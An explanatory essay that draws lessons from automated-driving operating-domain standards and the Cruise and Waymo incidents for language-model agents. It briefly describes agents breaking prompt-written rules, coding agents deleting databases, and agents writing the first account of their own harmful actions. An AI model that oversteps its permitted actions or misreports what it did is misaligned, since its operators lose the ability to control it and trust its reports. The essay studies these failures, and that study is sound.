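# Lessons from automated driving specification gaps for general-purpose AI agents

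## Operating domains, specification gaps and language-model agents

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can drive a vehicle for a sustained period without a human driver. Its manufacturer builds it for a stated set of conditions, such as certain streets, a top speed, fair weather and particular hours. Engineers call this set the operational design domain (ODD) and derive design requirements and test scenarios from it. Even so, some of the worst incidents in automated driving came from situations for which nobody had written a requirement.

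Language-model agents are a newer kind of automated system in which a language model uses software tools to carry out computer tasks that a person describes in ordinary language. People can ask an agent for almost anything, and it comes with no list of the conditions under which it is meant to operate. Agents, too, have begun to cause incidents, and engineers who want to learn from automated driving need to know how much of its safety vocabulary applies to agents.

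### What an operating domain contains

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2021), a taxonomy of driving automation from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system, including limits on weather, geography and time of day, and any road features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle that runs only within a defined military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Systems at Levels 1 to 4 have limited ODDs, while a Level 5 system has no such limits and must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could.

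*Road Vehicles* (2023), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard usually called ISO 34503, provides a format for writing an ODD. A developer describes the scenery (roads, junctions, signs and other fixed features), the environmental conditions (weather, light and network connection) and the moving elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Each attribute needs an objective measure. If a system can handle only light rain, the ODD should state the limit as less than 2.5 mm per hour. Limits can also depend on one another, so a vehicle might have a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

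In this format, everything inside a zone the developer names belongs to the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it. A developer who writes "the city centre, in daylight" therefore also includes street parades, burst water mains and film shoots there, even if nobody thought of them.

### What happens at the border

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that ISO 34503 uses the term "ODD border" without directly defining it. They describe the border as the attribute, or combination of attributes, that limits the ODD. While driving, the system compares the conditions around it with the ODD, and it should predict when it will reach the border early enough to act. If an exit is imminent, ISO calls for the system to begin bringing the vehicle to a stop, ask a person to take over, or continue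 in a mode with reduced performance. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) write in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* that, at the start of a trip, the system should refuse to engage unless it is inside its declared ODD.

In older technology, a person often kept the system within its operating limits. Aircraft designers, for example, could rely on the pilot's judgment to avoid extreme weather. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this no longer suffices once the human operator is gone. By default, the automated system then has to enforce its own limits, and it needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside its operational design domain (ODD).

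A domain exit is the moment a system leaves its ODD, whether or not it detects the change. In practice, this moment can be hard to pinpoint. In an example from J3016, a highway system that requires clearly visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded. The system can continue by using a digital map or following the car ahead, and SAE International does not necessarily count such a lapse as an exit. If the lines stay faded for longer, the system asks the person to take over.

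### Fallback and the stopped state

Fallback is what the system or a person does when the system cannot continue because something has failed or the vehicle has left its ODD. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, ISO's technically equivalent edition of J3016, assigns this task by level. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, and the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing a takeover request. If the request comes at a crash scene, the driver may steer around the scene and carry on. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must perform the fallback itself. After a failure in a city centre, a driverless car might switch on its hazard lights, move to the shoulder, park and call for help.

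That car has reached a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that serves to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Despite the name, the definition does not require the stopped state to be the safest one available. Koopman (2024) remarks in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk "need not be objectively 'minimal'". SAE International also states that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgment of how well a system performs.

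Brettin and colleagues distinguish the minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, because a stopped vehicle can still pose more risk than people accept. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. They concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback can count as unsafe. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that immobilised themselves to avoid a crash and so obstructed emergency crews. The city's fire department eventually reported 74 incidents of robotaxi interference of all kinds.

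Fallback also requires a system that still works. At Levels 4 and 5, the system that encountered the problem usually has to perform the fallback itself. If it is too badly damaged to do so, J3016 provides only a cruder "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane.

### Failures, insufficiencies and gaps

A vehicle can do something dangerous because of a component failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists examples such as photodetectors that lose sensitivity and firmware that crashes. ISO 26262 is the standard for such faults. Koopman and Widen observe that it is based on the implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

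The assumption is doubtful for a machine that has to interpret its surroundings, so a companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with vehicles that are dangerous even without such faults. ISO (2022) calls the cause a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system works as built but its design falls short, either in technical capability or in the specification. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives an example of each: a front radar with limited range, and a highway pilot that cannot handle uncommon freeway signs because its specification did not include them. Either can stay harmless until a particular circumstance, the triggering condition, makes it dangerous. Investigators identified no hardware or software failure behind the Cruise crash of October 2023, in which a robotaxi struck a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while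 pulling over. Koopman cites this finding as a reason to look beyond defects to functional insufficiencies.

The missing road signs are a specification gap, a situation that occurs in use and for which the requirements state either no behaviour or the wrong one. Gaps are harder to find than broken parts because a tester who checks a system against its requirements has nothing to check where a requirement is missing. Under ISO 21448, developers look for hazardous scenarios they did not know about and shrink that unknown set until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen note that this approach assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before they deploy the vehicle.

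The categories do overlap. A cracked lens is a component failure, but the harm may come only when moisture condenses behind the crack.

### What an agent consists of

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that language-model agents run in. At each step, the model either replies in text or proposes an action with one of its tools. If it proposes an action, the software around the model, called the harness, runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing again. The harness also gives the model its tools, permissions, instructions and memory. A tool may be a command line, a web browser, a connection to another company's service or a second agent. Credentials (passwords and access keys) determine what the tools can reach.

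Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server. The model proposes a command that lists the largest folders, and the harness runs it and returns the list. The model may then propose deleting a folder named "old". Permissions and credentials determine whether the deletion succeeds, and any harm depends on what the user keeps in the folder. Because much of this lies outside the model, the deployment is a more useful unit for judging safety than the model alone. A deployment is one model with one harness, set of tools, credentials and environment, used by one operator.

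General-purpose agents take on an open-ended set of tasks with broadly applicable tools. Hong and colleagues count Claude Code and OpenClaw among them, since both can edit files, run commands and use the internet. A domain-specific agent has a fixed scope and only the tools for it. For example, an airline's reservation agent can look up tickets and issue refunds, but it cannot browse the web or run arbitrary code. Its operator can write rules similar to those that define an automated vehicle's operating domain, such as a rule that the agent cannot help once a passenger has flown any part of the booking.

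Such rules are scarce for general-purpose agents. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and found that 85% state no verifiable requirements. 61% give no requirements at all, and another 24% give only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without explaining the word. The few benchmarks with verifiable rules all concern domain-specific agents. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation that bounded tasks and tools make it possible to list requirements. However, the review covers only what researchers have written so far, and someone may yet write good rules for a broader agent.

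Even a narrow agent can fail to stay within its written domain. *OffTopicEval* (2025) turned each language model into 21 purpose-specific agents and measured whether they refused requests outside their purpose while still accepting those inside it. This is roughly the test a vehicle faces at its ODD border. On three benchmarks of domain-specific agents, Hong and colleagues found that agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules were written only in the model's prompt. One airline agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, although a rule forbade it. In driving terms, this is a functional insufficiency rather than a specification gap, because the rule existed but the agent didn't follow it. Fixed checks in the harness eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

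### Why a general-purpose agent has no border

An engineer who tried to fill in the ISO 34503 format for a general-purpose agent would soon get stuck. Rainfall can be measured in millimetres per hour, but there is no comparable measure for a request such as "Sort out my invoices", and nobody can list in advance what people will ask for.

The agent can also chain its tools. With 20 tools, a ten-step task has 20<sup>10</sup> possible tool sequences, about ten trillion, not counting the different inputs each tool accepts. Situations on the road also combine endlessly, but a vehicle only steers, accelerates, brakes and signals, so engineers have to match a few actions to many situations. An agent with a command line has an open-ended range of actions as well as situations.

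Agent developers also know less about the environment their product will operate in. A robotaxi company can survey the streets of its service area before the first ride, whereas an agent's developer ships one product to many users without having seen their files, accounts or backups. The same delete command may clear a scratch folder on one machine and destroy the only copy of a customer database on another.

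Such an agent is less well specified than a Level 5 vehicle. Level 5 is defined by reference to a typically skilled human driver, and it includes a fallback for conditions that driver could not handle, such as pulling over and waiting in a white-out snowstorm. It is much less clear who the typically skilled person would be for a system that does both bookkeeping and server administration. And if nobody has stated the system's domain, it cannot detect that it has left that domain, so leaving cannot trigger a fallback. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) nevertheless proposes extending the ODD to general AI models.

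Even driving is only partly bounded. ISO acknowledges in its standard that, in all practical cases, the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) will not cover everything that occurs where the system operates. Koopman and Widen list robotaxis that dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street, and one that drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Such incidents can happen even when the street, speed and weather all match the ODD. Driving engineers have an incomplete list of operating conditions, while developers of general-purpose agents have hardly begun one, so the difference between the two fields is large but still one of degree.

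Applying lessons from automated driving to general-purpose agents raises three questions. First, can an operator write down an operating domain that is precise enough to check and still leaves the agent useful? Second, does patching a system after incidents, as companies often do, reduce the residual rate, meaning the rate at which situations that nobody has yet seen and repaired occur? Third, after something goes wrong, do agents stop, or do they immediately act again and add to the harm, as the Cruise vehicle did?

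## The Cruise robotaxi that stopped and then moved, October 2023

The question about post-error behaviour comes from a crash with an unusually detailed public record. In San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along the street. Cruise commissioned two investigations and released both reports in a filing to California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Neither firm assessed Cruise's wider safety practices. Koopman merged the timings from the two reports and drew the safety lessons they had left out. He also recommends assuming that both reports present events as favourably as possible to Cruise, which wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

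### The collision

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, where it meets Market Street. The robotaxi was in the lane nearest the kerb. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction, and a pedestrian began to cross on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her for more than a second and a half, and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

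The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
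| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers a second stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The robotaxi's software tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly until the Nissan struck her. Nearly two seconds before the impact, the paths the software predicted for them were already consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route, so a likely collision between two other road users did not affect its plan. Within a second of the impact, the software was tracking the pedestrian only intermittently. The robotaxi eventually braked because its software detected occupied space ahead.

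The robotaxi had also sped up while the pedestrian was walking through its lane, because the software predicted that she would clear the lane in time. She did, but the higher speed left less time to react when she came back. Koopman considers this acceleration inconsistent with a California rule that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or otherwise act to protect the pedestrian.

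Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, even allowing for the delay in its brake system. It started braking about half a second later than that and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the robotaxi needed to start braking.

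A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and more than another second to stop. But after the impact, Exponent writes, an alert driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating, as the robotaxi did.

### From the first stop to the second

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and selected a response. According to Exponent, the inputs included the type of object the car had hit and whether the contact was at the front, rear, left or right. To find the location, the software used the tracks of nearby objects from just before the impact. By then the pedestrian was so close to the car, and so low, that its lidar (laser range sensors) could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. From this poor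 track, the software placed her at the side of the car and classified a frontal collision as a side impact.

Because it had the impact location wrong, the software chose a milder response than an emergency stop. Cruise called this response an "outermost lane stop", and it was meant to take the car out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should have met this requirement without moving. However, Cruise's digital map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, and the software calculated that the car still had to move. If either the impact location or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

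The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. Cruise had contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona, but they did not watch the cars continuously and stepped in only when a car's software requested help. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the software sent a request after the crash but began the pullover without waiting for guidance. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact. According to interview notes in the Quinn Emanuel report, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

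Nobody can connect to a car, understand a crash scene and answer in a twentieth of a second, so the request worked only as a notification. It could have influenced the pullover only if the software had kept the car still until an answer arrived.

Exponent's published report gives no reason for this design other than the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been responding to months of criticism about robotaxis blocking streets. If so, the company had reduced blockages by making its cars quicker to move after a collision, when their surroundings are especially hard to interpret.

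The car stopped dragging the pedestrian after its software detected a fault in the wheels' motion. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and 3.8 seconds after impact the left front wheel was spinning fast enough to set off the traction control. The left rear wheel's rotation increasingly differed from that of the other wheels. At 5.8 seconds the software registered a malfunction and entered a "degraded state", one of several modes for a car with reduced driving capability. Exponent describes the result as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that this mode slows the car gradually. The car took another three seconds to stop.

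Without the wheel slip, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet. A left-side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. A fairly crude check for vehicle malfunctions limited the harm after the software that interprets the scene had failed to.

### A specified manoeuvre in an unspecified situation

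The dragging happened during a pullover that engineers had specified, and the software responded as designed for a side impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the company designed its system to perform a manoeuvre after a collision to minimise safety risks and other disruption. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

Cruise also had a rule for objects that the software could not identify. The collision software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians. Exponent concludes from this that the intermittent classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the pullover. The software was already treating the object as a possible person, but it was wrong about where she was.

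The design seems to have lacked a requirement for collisions that the software could not reliably locate. Exponent lists the four locations the software could report, and "unknown" is not among them. The software therefore reported a location from a few glimpses of one leg in the same form as it would have from a clear view of a whole person, and the car took an action that was safe only if that location was correct.

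One objection is that this was simply a perception failure. Cruise had a suitable response for a frontal collision with a pedestrian, and the car would have used it if the detector had worked. That would make the failure an insufficiency of technical capability under ISO 21448, the standard for vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction. Cruise responded by updating its collision detection software, which fits this reading.

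The objection is right about the detector, but the specification still had a gap. Any detector working from partial views after an impact will sometimes be wrong, so the requirements need to state what the car should do when the evidence is poor. Koopman proposes that an automated vehicle should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the vehicle. A system that followed this rule could still misjudge a collision, but it would need positive evidence that the way was clear before it moved.

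The robotaxi had enough information to apply the rule. Its software had tracked a pedestrian until a car a few feet away struck her, then lost track of her. Moments later the robotaxi hit something that the software presumed to be a person, and its anti-lock brakes activated as a wheel ran over her. Koopman argues that, given this history, the robotaxi should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again.

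A robotaxi that stays put under such a rule can obstruct traffic and emergency crews, and how often that happens depends on how often the rule applies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, covers 2,759 reports from Cruise about avoiding pedestrians and about what its cars did after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one. A rule requiring a car to hold its position after hitting a pedestrian would have applied in those five cases. Extending it to every contact the software could not locate would have stopped more cars, though NHTSA's totals do not show how many. Koopman considers a brief wait for remote assistance justified, whatever the public pressure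 to keep streets clear.

### The company's "edge case" and Koopman's reply

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a rapid fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". Other staff called the idea of predicting it an "insane hypothetical". A staff member argued in an internal message that nobody could reasonably expect the other car to speed up, hit the pedestrian and flip her into the robotaxi's lane.

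This view has some merit, because the sequence was strange and the police report found the Nissan's driver most at fault. Cruise also spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations to see whether the problem could recur. It estimated that its collision software could be involved in a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Koopman replies that a robotaxi has to expect other people to cause trouble and respond reasonably to the great majority of it. The pedestrian could, for example, have avoided the Nissan by running back into the robotaxi's path. Koopman also considers it quite foreseeable that a car will hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. More generally, developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

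The recall report supports Koopman on this point. It describes the triggering situation as a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path" of the car. That description fits someone who has tripped or collapsed as well as someone thrown by another car. The way this pedestrian ended up on the ground was extraordinary, but a requirement for what the car should do after hitting her would not have needed to mention it.

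How often a rare event occurs also depends on how far a fleet drives. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet would have between two and twenty such collisions in 200 million miles. The robotaxi company Waymo had logged that distance by February 2026, according to Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026). A company can therefore regard an event as negligible per mile and still have it happen repeatedly once its service grows. The calculation does not imply that Waymo's cars share Cruise's fault.

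### What Cruise reported and what it repaired

Cruise lost information about the dragging almost at once. Remote staff had seen and heard the crash but described it as a minor collision, and Cruise's incident team gave it the lower of two severity ratings. The company raised the rating two hours later. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors did. At the scene, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved after the impact. But the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning, from an engineering director who had worked out what happened from the remote centre's data.

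By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees had received information about the dragging. Staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that included it, but poor internet connections interrupted the video in several meetings. Nobody pointed out the second movement to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or NHTSA, although notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA record a senior company lawyer's view that it was the "Biggest issue candidly". San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw the whole video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

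Journalists saw a video that ended at the impact. Communications staff kept telling them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", even after senior members of the team knew otherwise. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company's leaders were fixated on correcting early news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan.

Cruise's first two written reports had the same omission. NHTSA requires companies to describe events before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, due within a day, left out the pullover and the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about them, but a deputy general counsel and the communications director reviewed the text. Cruise repeated the narrative in its ten-day report and added that there were no updates. Only the thirty-day report described the dragging, after General Motors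 had urged a closer review.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, although it interviewed none of them. But Cruise later agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed a separate civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also records that Cruise had found and amended four earlier crash reports that lacked necessary details about the role or performance of its driving system. The October 2023 omission was therefore part of a wider weakness in how Cruise described its software's role in crashes.

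The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the missing information, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. Vogt resigned, other executives left, and the company cut its workforce by 24%. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

In November Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to the recall report, the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but the report does not explain how. Cruise might have improved its detection of people lying close to the car, or it might have programmed the car to stay stopped whenever the location of an impact was uncertain. The second change would cover many more situations than the first. Road experience is of little help in judging the repair, because Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its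 investigation in January 2025.

### Other robotaxis that moved after contact

Cruise's recall changed only Cruise's software. Bauranov, a consultant and former aviation safety researcher, argues that the rest of the industry did not learn enough from the crash. In his main example, about eight months after the crash, a Waymo car struck a metal barrier while turning and then began to pull over. The barrier caught on the car, which pushed it forward and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. Bauranov also writes that NHTSA's crash database includes cases from the two years after the Cruise crash in which robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

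The barrier incident is similar in that the car also tried to leave traffic after an impact while something was still caught on or under it, and the movement caused further damage. The broader claim is harder to assess because the essay doesn't give the number of cases or identify individual records in the database. Without a count and the distance driven, readers cannot tell whether such movements are common or becoming more common.

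Moving after contact is not always a mistake, either. A car that has brushed a traffic cone may be safer at the kerb than in a live lane, and getting out of traffic is a normal part of fallback. To decide whether a recorded crash repeats the Cruise failure, an investigator would need to know whether the software had established what the car hit, and where that object or person was, before the car moved. Companies' crash narratives may not include this. Bauranov notes that operators publish only limited accounts of their accidents, and that Tesla's summaries in the database are redacted.

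Bauranov proposes a remedy from aviation. When the Federal Aviation Administration finds an unsafe condition, it can issue a directive that defines the condition and requires each operator to show that it has fixed the problem. Bauranov would give NHTSA a similar power over automated vehicles, so that if one fleet showed a hazardous behaviour, every other company would have to test for it. The directive would describe the vehicle's behaviour and leave the software to the company. In this case, it might require a car to stay still after an impact until its operator can account for whatever it hit.

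The industry is divided on regulation. Bauranov counts Waymo and Aurora among the companies that see public trust as a condition for growth, and reports that Waymo's chief executive has expressed support for government regulation. Tesla resists standardised reporting and external oversight. Bauranov also acknowledges that Waymo's record of two deaths in 200 million miles is somewhat better than that of human drivers. That figure is relevant to overall safety, but a fleet with a good average can still handle the moments after a collision badly.

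### Four features to look for elsewhere

The Cruise crash involved a particular sensor arrangement, a particular map and a person under a car. To find out whether the same failure occurs in other automated systems, including coding agents that have deleted databases, an investigator can look for four more general features:

- A wrong picture of the situation. The system acts on a description that is false, often while evidence against it is available, as the camera's view of the pedestrian's legs was.
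- An automatic next action. The design or the system's own routine leads straight from that description to a further action that is hard to undo.
- No pause for help. The system may send a request, but it acts before anyone can realistically answer.
- An incomplete report. The account that reaches the people in charge leaves out the further action or what it did.

The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian because it perceived the scene incorrectly, pulled over automatically, and did not pause first. Correcting any one of these would probably have kept the car still. Perception in confusing scenes is hard to perfect, but engineers can add a pause without knowing what the next such scene will look like.

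The incomplete report delayed regulators' understanding of a fault while the rest of the fleet was still driving, though it did not add to the pedestrian's injuries. People were responsible for the omission, since the car had recorded the dragging on video. Reporting by language-model agents may have to be examined differently, because the agent that took the harmful action often also writes the first account of it.

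## Waymo and stopped school buses: repair after each incident

Cruise closed before road experience could show whether its recall had worked. Alphabet's Waymo has kept driving since its recall over school buses, so its record is a better test of incident-driven patching, which means changing a system after an incident so that it handles the same situation next time.

Waymo was unusually well placed to patch the problem. Texas has a simple rule that drivers who meet a stopped school bus showing its stop signals must stop and stay stopped. School buses run at known hours on streets inside Waymo's operational design domain. Waymo also owns every affected car and can update them all within days.

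### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. The vehicle safety regulator NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

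Cameras on Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) buses in Texas recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause they found. The driving software includes features that stop a car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. The features existed before the release but had not previously caused this behaviour.

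Waymo decided on 30 October to release a software fix ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing the way for other vehicles. The formal recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the update.

In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers complained that five of the 19 violations had come after Waymo assured them on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo did not agree to this.

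These five violations are weaker evidence against the repair than the letter suggests. All 19 violations happened by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the update, so some of the cars may still have had the old software.

The later violations are harder to dismiss. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* describes one on 1 December, when the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 violations by mid-January 2026, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports 25 tickets by early March. On these figures, violations in Austin fell from about 1.5 a week in the autumn to about 0.6 a week between mid-November and mid-January, a period that includes the winter holidays.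 Only one more ticket followed in the next eight weeks or so. Waymo's changes most likely caused this decline, but they did not stop the violations entirely.

### The regulator returns in November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a recall fixed the defect, and opening one is not a finding that the repair failed. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo reported the update complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

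NHTSA's count and Waymo's reply can both be correct. A citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and the months since March include the summer holidays. Most incidents could also fall after a given date without the rate having risen, because Waymo's fleet was growing. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars in October 2025, about a third fewer than the recall covered two months later.

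Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes, based on the filing, that the total number of incidents is confidential. Austin's published count shows the opposite pattern to NHTSA's, with 19 violations before the update was complete and about six afterwards. Most of the later incidents in NHTSA's total therefore probably came from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

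A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but the public documents do not give Waymo's answer.

### Why one rule needed several repairs

The violations seem to have had more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. If the district ticketed every one, Waymo had not linked at least seven of them to this fault, and even a perfect repair might not have prevented those seven. The November update also changed how the cars behave around school buses in other ways, which the recall report does not describe.

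The recalled fault was the kind of specification gap in which the requirements state the wrong behaviour. Keeping out of a bus's way and staying put while children board are both sensible rules, but the software prioritised them wrongly when both seemed to apply. A tester who checked each rule separately could easily have missed this. In the Cruise crash, too, a rule about not obstructing traffic caused a car to move when it should have stayed still.

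The scene also has many variants. NHTSA's request for information lists four cases: passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, passing one that is loading or unloading, passing one that is finishing, and passing one at any time while its stop arm is out. In each case, the car can approach the bus from behind, head-on or from a side street. Koopman notes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a car stops at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then goes, but has to stay stopped for one on a school bus until the sign folds back. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all.

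A detection problem contributed to an incident on 12 January 2026, although a human made the last error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a prompt to remote assistance asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, and there were no crashes.

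The November software change had corrected the priority between two rules, but the car still had no effective safeguard against a wrong answer from the remote assistance agent in Michigan.

Repairs are also difficult to check, because a small test can expose a gross fault but can't establish that a rare one is gone. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Hafezizadeh reports two or three more violations afterwards. If a car wrongly passed one stopped bus in 1,000, it would still have about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 encounters in a row correctly. A tester would therefore need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. A parking lot also lacks most of the traffic that surrounds a bus on a street.

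Koopman adds that retraining on a troublesome case may not work. He suspects that end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained system converts sensor data into driving decisions, is to blame. With such a system, engineers may struggle to find the training data that would remove an unwanted behavior. Koopman presents this as speculation, and Waymo's recall report attributes the original fault to a more ordinary cause.

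### What the crash-reporting order leaves out

A company can only repair problems it knows about. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Cruise filed its incomplete reports under this order. When a Waymo car struck a child near a California elementary school on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

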